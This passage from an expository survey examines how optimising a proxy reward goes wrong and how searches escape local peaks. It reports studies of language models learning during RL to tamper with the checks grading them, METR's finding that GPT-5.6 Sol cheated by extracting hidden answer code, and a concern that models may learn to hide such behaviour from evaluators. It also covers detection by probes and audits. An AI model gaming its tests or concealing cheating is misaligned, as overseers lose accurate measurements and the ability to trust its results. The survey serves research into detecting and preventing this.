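They tried two ways of forcing the model to explore. The first was a new prompt that encouraged it to try different rewriting strategies. The second subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input. This is a crude relative of novelty search, which rewards a search for finding behaviour unlike what it has found before. The results on HotpotQA were:

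| Training condition | Retrieval score | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt with a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the copying was an exploration failure, although they call it "reward hacking". The new prompt raised the score from 0.671 to 0.694 under the same reward, so the first model had stopped below the highest available score. If copying had exploited a fault in the reward, more exploration would not have led the model away from it. However, besides encouraging exploration, the new prompt removed an instruction to copy, so training started from a different point.

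The penalty made the model change almost every query, but the score fell by 0.002, which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that some original queries were already the best available. If so, the reward was already correct for those queries, and adding the penalty made it slightly misspecified.

The score may also have been misspecified from the start. If the retrieval system penalises good rewrites because it learned the benchmark's exact wording, the score underrates rewrites that would help elsewhere. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because the score was also the only measure of quality.

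### A shortcut that models abandoned and took up again

In the third case, the shortcut earned the highest possible reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. They deliberately left the models able to earn that reward by interfering with the check on their answers, but never prompted them to do so. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classes this kind of behaviour as environment-level exploitation, because the model changes the system that evaluates it.

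Training went through three phases, and the pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models:

1. For roughly the first 10 updates, the models often tried the shortcut, but in a form that usually failed and earned little.
2. From about update 10 to update 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, but seldom succeeded because the problems were hard for them.
3. After about update 25, they returned to the shortcut in a different form that worked, and it came to dominate the rest of training.

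Someone who inspected the models at update 20 might have concluded that training had cured them of the shortcut.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to the shortcut because honest solutions earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways. First, they used easier problems. Phi-4-mini, the 4-billion-parameter model, then kept solving problems honestly and never entered the third phase. The Llama model solved fewer of the easier problems and still went back to the shortcut. Second, they capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 outputs. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and brought the shortcut back sooner in both models. The second test is stronger evidence because it changes how much the models learn from honest solutions without changing the problems.

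The logit rule may explain this. An honest solution and a successful shortcut earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage, and the logit of the more common one grows faster. In the simplest case, if the model produces working shortcuts twice as often as correct solutions, the shortcut's logit grows twice as fast as the honest solution's. Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which helped them find a working shortcut, but they did not test this separately.

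The final behaviour resulted from a misspecified reward, which gave its highest score to outputs that did not solve the problem. Phi-4-mini ended up using this shortcut 99.9 per cent of the time, so it had maximised the reward almost perfectly. The scarcity of genuine solutions is an exploration problem, and it helped determine whether the model settled on the shortcut or on solving the problems, which earned the same reward. Better exploration could therefore have kept a model solving the problems, as easier problems did for Phi-4-mini, but the shortcut would still have earned the highest score.

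Wu and Tang also looked for signs of the shortcut inside the models. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. In each pair, one sentence described gaming a measure and the other described doing the work properly. For 60 of the pairs, they recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence, then averaged the differences between the paired sentences to get a direction in activation space. Projecting a new output's activations onto that direction gives it a "shortcut" score, and the method ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly.

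During training, the average shortcut score rose as the shortcut was used more, and stayed flat in runs where the shortcut was unavailable. The score also separated individual outputs well. Its AUC was 97.0, meaning that a random output that used the shortcut scored higher than a random one that did not about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Similar probes for verbosity, formality and coding style reached only 51 to 57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the shortcut less closely.

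The probe supplies information that the reward lacks, since a shortcut and a solution receive the same reward. Wu and Tang used the probe to reduce the reward for outputs with above-average shortcut scores. They then measured how often the trained models used the shortcut when it was available, and how many problems the models solved when it was not.

| Training condition | Shortcut use, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Shortcut use, Llama | Problems solved, Llama |
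|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut available | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut available, reward reduced using the probe | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Shortcut unavailable | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The adjusted reward recovered much of the lost ability, but the models still used the shortcut in a substantial minority of cases. Using an outside language model to judge whether each output gamed the check worked somewhat less well, leaving shortcut use at 31.6 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 23.6 per cent for Llama. Wu and Tang accept that it is generally simpler to stop a model from interfering with its tests. Doing so corrects the reward directly, but only works for a shortcut that someone already knows about.

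## How a proxy peak might be recognised

Wu and Tang could correct the reward because they already knew about the shortcut. To find an unknown fault, someone first has to notice that the search has stopped at a proxy peak, and the most obvious checks don't help.

A flat slope in the proxy does not show whether a climber has reached the true maximum. In the thirteen-option row, the climber stops at x = 9, but the best option is x = 7, where the proxy is still rising. The system's confidence in its score doesn't help either, because even a complete search of U gives no information about V.

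A high score doesn't show how the system achieved it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it used software tasks to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same set of attempts.

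| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It could also overestimate the model, since any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

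### Audits

An audit is a direct but laborious measurement of V at a chosen option. Auditing x = 9 gives 3, which shows that the proxy overrates this option by 6. It doesn't show that a better option exists, since V might be even lower everywhere else. A second audit, at x = 2, gives 4, so x = 9 can't be the global maximum of V. Proving that a peak is the global maximum of V is much harder. Unless something else is known about V, it requires auditing every option, for the same reason that a search can't rule out a hidden bump in U.

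The choice of what to audit matters as much as the number of audits. Auditing the three resting points, x = 2, 9 and 11, gives V = 4, 3 and 1, so the auditor would pick x = 2 and miss x = 7, where V is 8. Auditing the five options on the climb from x = 5 to x = 9 gives 2, 5, 8, 6 and 3, which includes the 8 at x = 7. If the auditor knows that V rises once along this path and then falls, three audits are enough. V is 5 at x = 6, 8 at x = 7 and 6 at x = 8, so the highest point on the path must be x = 7.

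When a developer trains a model, the path consists of copies saved at different stages of training. Auditing these copies works well against Goodharting, because the search has already passed a good option. (Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule also picks a point on the path, but it uses a bound on the angle between proxy and goal instead of audits.) Auditing fails if the search never came near a good option. Only three of the thirteen starts lead through x = 7. A climber that starts at x = 12 goes straight to x = 11, and auditing its whole path gives only the values 0 and 1.

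An audit can also mislead if it is done at the wrong time. Wu and Tang's models had almost stopped using their shortcut at update 20, but soon began using it again.

### A falling correlation

If somebody can measure V at many points during training, they can track how well it correlates with U. On the climb from x = 5 to x = 9, the correlation is 0.99 over the first three options, 0.50 over the middle three and −0.99 over the last three. V falls at x = 8, but the correlation doesn't turn negative until x = 9, so watching V would be simpler in this example. With noisy measurements, or many different outputs at each stage, the correlation can add information that the average of V lacks.

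Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked a proxy reward and the true reward while training Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. For the proxy, they rewarded the model for citations, legal jargon and the length of its answer. The true reward, which they recorded but didn't use in training, was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Over about 15,000 outputs, the smoothed proxy rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Their correlation, calculated over a moving window, hovered around zero and ended at −0.02.

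The true reward gives little idea of how badly things went. On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent, mainly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. The average true reward on those questions can be worked out from the published rates:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.10 |
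| After training | 7.2% | 3.7% | 89.1% | 0.035 |

Before training, wrong answers had cancelled out most of the correct ones in the average, so it hardly changed when both kinds disappeared. Even a direct measurement of the goal can hide a collapse if it summarises the goal badly.

This happened because the proxy rewarded the model for writing more words than would fit in the limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model had to put its answer last. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of room. They also trained only one model, with one random seed.

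The correlation was near zero for most of the run, so this was hardly a good proxy that later failed. Sahoo and Shenk's reward never depended on whether an answer was correct, and measuring the correlation on the untrained model's outputs might have been enough to reject that reward. A falling correlation can also be a false alarm, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, where the correlation among the selected options shrinks towards zero while V keeps rising.

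Tracking the correlation requires correct answers, which are often expensive, so Sahoo and Shenk also tried two checks that don't need them. The first scored how lawyerly an output looked, using the same three features as the reward, and depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly all outputs scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones. The second checked whether citations looked plausible. All 12 case names it found in the trained model's outputs passed, but to pass, a name needed only three or more letters for each party. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

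### Disagreement among several proxies

Another way to check a proxy without measuring V is to build several proxies and see where they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by training 25 reward models, differing only in their random seeds, for each of three tasks and three model sizes. On ordinary data the models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models pretrained separately on general text each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks. On one of these, summarising online posts, training a language model against one of the reward models increased the disagreement among them.

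Disagreement between proxies can show that a search has reached a region where at least some of them are unreliable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models gave better results than using one, especially when the five were pretrained separately. However, the combination still failed where all five made the same mistake. For example, language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

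Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why in terms of variances. Suppose the error of each of J judges is the sum of two independent parts: one shared by all the judges, with variance s, and one specific to that judge, with variance w. Averaging the scores leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the other by J, so the error of the average has variance s + w/J. The average disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is w(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on s. Two invented panels of five judges illustrate this.

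| | Shared variance s | Individual variance w | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| Panel B | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.2 |

Panel B's judges disagree with each other 16 times as much as panel A's, but panel B's average is more accurate. Enlarging panel A to 100 judges would reduce the error variance of its average only from 1.05 to 1.0025.

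Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores can reveal an error shared by all the judges. If three judges give an output 8, 8 and 9, its true quality may be about 8, or it may be 2 with every judge overrating it by about 6. The scores and the disagreement between the judges would be the same in either case. The two-goals argument therefore applies to several proxies as well as to one.

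A search makes the shared error matter more, because it favours outputs that the panel overrates. If the errors have light tails and the search picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, Afrin and Shihab show that the panel overrates the chosen output by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias. For normally distributed errors, v is the error variance of the panel's average. For panel A, the limit rises only from about 3.1 with 100 candidates to 4.4 with 10,000, but adding judges would hardly reduce it.

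Experiments with language models as judges suggest that shared errors are common. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell while the evaluators' score kept rising. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. A majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70 per cent of the time would be right on about 95 per cent of questions if their errors were independent.

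### Distance from familiar behaviour

People usually choose a proxy because it works on behaviour they have already seen. If a system moves far from that behaviour, the proxy may no longer work, so developers often limit how far the system can move. Whether the limit helps depends on how they measure the distance.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an output x has probability P(x) under the new policy and Q(x) under the original one, then

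KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

An alternative is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) (P(x)/Q(x) − 1).

The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero if the policies are identical, but chi-squared gives far more weight to outputs that the new policy has made much more likely. If a rare output becomes a million times as likely, its new probability is multiplied by about 14 in the KL sum and by almost a million in the chi-squared sum.

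Kwa and colleagues exploit a heavy-tailed reward with policies that can stay arbitrarily close to the original policy in KL divergence, because they produce outputs with enormous errors only very rarely. Suppose the original policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy that produces such errors with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10, whatever t is.

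| Error above | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 | 10¹¹ |

The last policy's high score comes entirely from rare, extreme errors, but its KL divergence from the original policy is very small. Its chi-squared divergence does grow. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can't gain so much reward this way when the reward is light-tailed, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small rise in average reward.

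The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues attacked one reward model directly, searching for the highest-scoring text they could find. They calculated that if a language model produced this text 1 per cent of the time, the KL divergence would be 13.35, which is very large, but the average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

*Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee that uses the chi-squared divergence. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under the original policy, and measure the gains in U and V in standard deviations under that policy. Then

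gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The reasoning goes like this:

1. Rescale U and V so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the original policy.
2. Split U into r × V and √(1 − r²) × W, where W is uncorrelated with V and has the same mean and standard deviation.
3. A policy at a chi-squared divergence of χ² can raise the average of W by at most √χ² (this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).
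4. If U gains more than W can account for, the rest must come from V.

In the thirteen-option row, an original policy that picks an option at random gives an average V of 2.85 and a correlation of 0.51. A new policy that picks each option with probability proportional to its proxy score has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.36. The formula guarantees the new policy an average V of at least 3.22, and the actual average is 3.54, which is better than the 3 that a perfect search of U achieves. The perfect search has a divergence of 12, so the formula guarantees only that V is at least −3.1, which is useless because V is never negative.

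For a system that acts over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the divergence to visit counts instead of action probabilities. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy may give only slightly less insulin than the original at each step, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. The experiments compared both kinds of limit in five settings. The table shows median true rewards (higher is better).

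| Setting | Original policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

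(The language model gives a single reply to each prompt, so the limits on actions and on visit counts are the same for it.)

All of these limits worked far better than none, but chi-squared was not always the best. In the pandemic setting, a KL limit that covered only how often each situation was visited did better, at −10.24. In the tomato grid, training directly on the true reward reached only 8.54, so those runs must have stopped short of the maximum.

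The comparison also depends on access to V. The table gives each method's result at the best strength of limit, which was found by measuring the true reward. The formula suggests a strength, but this depends on r, which must be estimated by measuring V on the original policy's behaviour. This is easier than measuring V everywhere, because the behaviour is familiar.

Distance can mislead in both directions. A good new idea is as unfamiliar as an exploit, so a strict limit on distance blocks both. But in Wahi's proxy B, the overrated output was already the most common one, so the true reward fell as soon as the system began to move away from its starting point.

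### Comparison with a trusted policy

Instead of treating distance itself as suspicious, one can ask whether the new behaviour is actually better than the old. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* turns this comparison into a method for correcting the proxy:

1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
2. Show a judge pairs of episodes, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better.
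3. Learn a correction to add to the proxy so that it agrees with the judge. Where the original proxy already agreed, keep the correction small. Where it disagreed, mainly lower the score of the worse episode.
4. Repeat with the corrected proxy.

Suppose the reference in the thirteen-option row is x = 2, where V is 4. A perfect search of U ends at x = 9, where V is 3, so the judge prefers x = 2. The correction lowers the proxy score at x = 9 to below 4. The highest proxy score is now at x = 8, where V is 6. The judge prefers x = 8 to x = 2, and the proxy already scores it higher, so the process stops. Two comparisons have raised V from 3 to 6, but V is higher still at x = 7.

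The paper proves only that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference. The proof requires a judge who never makes a mistake, comparisons between all the episodes that the two policies can produce, and a corrected proxy that agrees with every judgement. A better reference can improve the result. If the reference were x = 7, the judge would reject x = 9, 8 and 11 in turn, and the search would end at x = 7. If it were x = 0, the judge would prefer x = 9, and the method would leave the proxy unchanged.

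In experiments on four of the settings above (all except the language model), policies trained on the repaired proxies did better than the reference. The method generally needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and it matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference was randomly initialised. However, the judge was simulated from the true reward, so these results don't show how well the method works when human judges misunderstand what they are looking at. A repair also covers only the faults that the search has exposed so far, and in the glucose setting, training for longer on the repaired proxy eventually made the true reward deteriorate.

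### What an agent can check by itself

An agent can compare its behaviour with a saved copy of its earlier policy, and notice when its own measures of success disagree. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) automates a check of this kind. Its reward model scores outputs on three dimensions, roughly helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. During training, a monitor tracks how much of the variation between outputs each dimension accounts for, and measures the KL divergence of these shares from their starting values. If the shares start at a third each and become 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.46. When the divergence passes a threshold, the monitor reduces the weight of the dominant dimension and tightens the limit on how far the policy can move.

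A model trained this way won 56.5 per cent of comparisons with a reference model, after adjusting for length, while one trained on a conventional single reward won 41.9 per cent. But the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, another language model and so another proxy. The monitor uses no outside information. If all three dimensions overrate the same outputs and the shares stay the same, the divergence remains zero.

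An agent may also have a record of how it earned its score. The record of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt would include the step where it extracted the hidden source code. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what METR wanted from the task, so the agent can recognise it as cheating only if it knows the rules and the rules cover the case. Wu and Tang's activation probe detects something similar from outside the agent, but to build it, Wu and Tang had to choose examples of gaming a measure.

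The other methods all require access to the goal. Only someone who can measure V, at least roughly, can audit an option, estimate the correlation r, judge whether new behaviour is better than old, or discover an error that all the proxies share. That person also has to decide when the information is worth obtaining.

An auditor might use a stronger language model as a stand-in for V and compare a panel of judges with it. If the stand-in rates an output 2 points too low, every judge seems to overrate it by 2 points. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the stand-in looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. To separate the two, they measure the judges' errors against each of two stand-ins and calculate the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the stand-ins' mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' mistakes, the noise cancels out and the judges'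 real shared error remains. They recommend two different kinds of measurement, such as an exact test and a separate judge, because two similar language models are likely to share mistakes.

A proxy peak is harder to recognise when the system can hide what it does. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether such a model has improved or is avoiding detection, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

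## Exploration: what gets a search off a peak

A search that moves in small steps usually has to accept worse scores for a time to leave a peak, with no guarantee that anything better lies beyond. In the thirteen-option row, the climber at x = 2 has a proxy score of 4. The nearest higher score is 5, at x = 6, and the options in between score 3, 1 and 2.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing lets the climber go downhill at random, often at first and more rarely later. The name comes from the treatment of solids, where slow cooling gives the atoms time to settle into a low-energy arrangement. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, applied the idea to computer design, including the placement and wiring of components. They also tried it on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the cheapest route through a list of cities, using lists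 of up to several thousand.

At each step, the climber picks a neighbour at random. If the neighbour scores at least as high, the climber moves there. If the neighbour scores lower by an amount d, the climber moves there with probability

exp(−d/T),

where T is a number called the temperature. The chapter *Simulated Annealing* gives the same rule for costs, with a rise in cost in place of a drop in score.

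At T = 1, the climber accepts the step from x = 2 to x = 3, a drop of 1, with probability 0.37. It accepts the next step, to x = 4, with probability 0.14, because the drop is 2. The chance of accepting both is exp(−3), or about 5 per cent. From x = 4 every step towards x = 9 is uphill, so the climber accepts any that it tries. Going back is much less likely, because the descent from x = 9 to x = 4 is a total drop of 8, and the chance of accepting every step of it is about 0.03 per cent.

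A high temperature makes the climber wander almost at random, while a low one makes it behave like an ordinary hill climber. At T = 0.5, the 5 per cent chance falls to 0.25 per cent. The usual compromise is to start with a high temperature and gradually lower it, and *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* proves how slow the cooling has to be. If the temperature at step t is c/ln(1 + t), the climber's chance of being at a global maximum approaches 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest false peak. A false peak's depth is how far the climber must descend from it before it can reach something higher. The depth is 3 for the peak at x = 2 and 1 for the peak at x = 11, so c must be at least 3.

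A rough calculation shows why. Under this schedule, the chance of accepting a total drop of 3 around step t is (1 + t)^(−3/c). With c = 3 this is 1/(1 + t), and the sum over all steps is infinite, so the climber eventually gets out. With c = 2 the sum is only about 1.6, so the climber may stay at x = 2 forever.

The guarantee requires very slow cooling. With c = 3, the temperature reaches 0.5 after about 400 steps, but takes about 10¹³ steps to reach 0.1. Faster cooling loses the guarantee, and someone who doesn't know the landscape usually doesn't know the depth of its peaks either.

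### Random restarts

A simpler method is to climb again from a new random start and keep the best result. Six of the thirteen starts lead to x = 9. If five starts are chosen uniformly at random, the probability that none leads there is (7/13)⁵, or about 4.5 per cent, so at least one reaches it about 95 per cent of the time.

Restarts avoid the walk through the valley, but each new climb usually begins below the best peak found so far and uses nothing from the earlier climbs. They work well here because the basin of x = 9 covers nearly half the row. If that basin held only one start in a million, a 95 per cent chance of success would take about three million restarts. Baritompa and Stephens's limits on randomised search apply to both restarts and annealing whenever a run has to stop.

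### Deceptive objectives

The reward in Jueng's +5 grid was deceptive because its slope led away from its highest point, although the best policy still led to the goal. The proxy U is deceptive in the same way for a climber at x = 3, because the slope leads left to x = 2 while the highest point is to the right, at x = 9. It is not deceptive for a climber at x = 5.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use a looser definition, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time. (An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, selects some as parents and makes the next generation from altered copies of them.) Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart seems the direct way out but achieves nothing, and the person has to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards.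 Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate steps "stepping stones" and complain that objectives often give them a low score.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its slope helps a search reach it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes an example from Picbreeder, a website where users evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. Users arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations, but when experimenters made that picture the explicit objective, 20 automated attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

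The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the users would have been happy with any interesting picture, whereas the automated search had to reproduce one particular picture that somebody chose afterwards. It still shows that resemblance to the skull was a poor way to identify the pictures that led to it.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to stop following the objective. Novelty search works like this:

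1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up.
2. Measure how far this behaviour is from its k nearest neighbours, among both the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. The average of these distances is the candidate's novelty.
3. Add the behaviour to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Choose the most novel candidates as parents of the next generation.
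5. Stop when a candidate meets the goal.

The goal appears only in the last step. Suppose a search of the thirteen-option row has recorded x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, treats x itself as the behaviour, and uses k = 2. A return to x = 2 has a novelty of 0.5, because its two nearest neighbours are at distances 0 and 1. The option x = 4 has a novelty of 1.5, so the search chooses it, although its proxy score is only 1. The same rule takes the search on to x = 12. It reaches x = 7 and x = 9 on the way, but stops at one of them only if that option meets a test included in step 5.

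Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The objective-based search scored a robot by how close it finished to the goal. Only a robot that reaches the goal gets the highest score, so the score is correctly specified, but dead ends that run close to the goal make it deceptive. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its behaviour, with everything else kept the same.

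In the easier of two mazes, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the objective-based search about 56,000. In the harder maze, the robot has to move well away from the goal before it can get there. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. The objective-based search solved it in three, no better than a search that selected parents at random, which solved it in four.

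Much of this success depends on conditions the experimenters set. When they removed two of the outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could keep reaching new places in the empty space outside without getting better at navigating the maze. The objective-based search solved it in 2. It also mattered which behaviour they recorded. When they recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, since this measure treats robots in quite different parts of the maze as the same. But even a coarse grid that distinguished only 16 final positions still led to solutions, about three times more slowly.

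### Later maze experiments

Two later groups kept the mazes and changed what the search rewards. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, reward robots for finishing far from predicted positions. Their algorithm makes these predictions by sorting each generation's final positions into clusters and extending each cluster's recent movement in a straight line. Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, scatter "sugars" at random over the maze and reward only the first robot to collect each one. This favours new routes without measuring novelty.

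The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Experiment | Maze | Objective | Novelty | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravina and colleagues | Very hard | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 99 of 100 (surprise) |
| Gravina and colleagues | Extremely hard | 0 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 67 of 100 (surprise) |
| Herel and colleagues | Hard | 0 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 35 of 50 (sugar) |
| Herel and colleagues | Super-hard | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 24 of 50 (sugar) |

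Following the objective failed every time in all four rows. Novelty search's success varied a good deal, even on similar mazes. It solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs for Lehman and Stanley but in fewer than half for Herel and colleagues, who used a different kind of network and a simpler evolutionary algorithm.

People designed these mazes to be deceptive. Gravina and colleagues also generated 60 mazes at random and ran each method 50 times on each, with fixed settings. Novelty search succeeded more often than the objective-based search in 40 per cent of the mazes and less often in 15 per cent. Surprise search did better than novelty search in 40 per cent and worse in 8 per cent. So ignoring the objective often helped on randomly generated mazes too, but it hurt on a fair number of them.

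Gravina and colleagues are not sure why surprise search does better. One possible reason is that it can return to places it has already visited, which novelty search discourages. A robot with a more developed network might get further from the same spot the second time.

### Repairing the slope

When the slope of an objective misleads a search, another remedy is to change the slope and leave the highest point where it is. Woolley and Stanley reran the hard maze, and rewarding closeness to the goal again seldom worked, succeeding in 4 of 30 runs. They then rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route, which took about 27,000 trials on average, compared with 33,000 for novelty search. The well-shaped objective therefore did about as well as having no objective, but writing it required knowing the route.

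Woolley and Stanley also let people guide the search. Six users looked at small sets of robot paths, picked the promising ones and chose whether to continue with a short novelty search, a single ordinary generation or a push towards the goal. They solved the hard maze in about 7,500 trials on average, with around 32 choices per run. The users could see the whole maze, which surely helped, but so could whoever placed the waypoints. Woolley and Stanley think people also noticed things that are hard to express in a formula, such as a needless loop in a robot's path.

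In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) reply to Lehman and Stanley with a method that doesn't require anyone to know the route. They split the objective into parts. In the maze, a robot earns reward at each step for getting closer to the goal, and they add up this reward separately for each region. They then use lexicase selection to choose parents. For each parent, it puts the partial objectives in a new random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, keeps the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate is left or the objectives run out.

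For example, suppose robot A earns 5 in the left half of a maze and 0 in the right, while robot B earns 1 and 3. A search that used the totals would prefer A, by 5 to 4. Lexicase selection picks B whenever it considers the right half first, which is half the time. B survives despite its lower total, so it can serve as a stepping stone.

Boldi and colleagues compared splitting the objective with MAP-Elites, which deliberately maintains diversity by storing the best candidate found so far for each kind of behaviour. In a deceptive maze, both methods found robots that reached the goal, and splitting the objective found them faster. Searching with the undivided objective failed. The second task was to find a path that takes a chess knight to every square of the board exactly once. Splitting the objective into 16 or 64 parts produced longer valid paths than MAP-Elites did.

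This is good evidence that a search can do without an explicit reward for diversity, but it comes from ten runs per method and does not include novelty search. In a non-deceptive maze where the aim was to reach as many places as possible, splitting the reward by time led to less exploration than splitting it by region. Like annealing, lexicase selection and novelty search keep some candidates that the total score alone would reject.

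### Better search of the wrong function

In the mazes, a better search always helped, because the highest-scoring robot had reached the goal. But a climber in the thirteen-option row that moves from x = 2 to the highest proxy score, at x = 9, lowers the goal value from 4 to 3.

Annealing shows this gradually. Suppose the climber tries left or right with equal probability, stays put if it tries to step off the end of the row, and runs for a very long time at a fixed temperature. The share of its time that it spends at each option is then proportional to exp(U/T), which gives these averages:

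| Temperature | Average proxy U | Average goal V |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 4.5 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.82 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 3.39 |
| Close to zero | 9.0 | 3.00 |

As the temperature falls, the proxy U keeps rising, while the goal V rises and then falls. The slow cooling that guarantees the global maximum of U therefore guarantees a worse result on V than stopping at T = 1.

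Restarts have a smaller effect in the same direction. A single climb from a random start ends at an average of 6.8 on the proxy and 3.08 on the goal. Taking the climb with the highest proxy score out of five raises the proxy average to 8.9 and lowers the goal average to 2.93.

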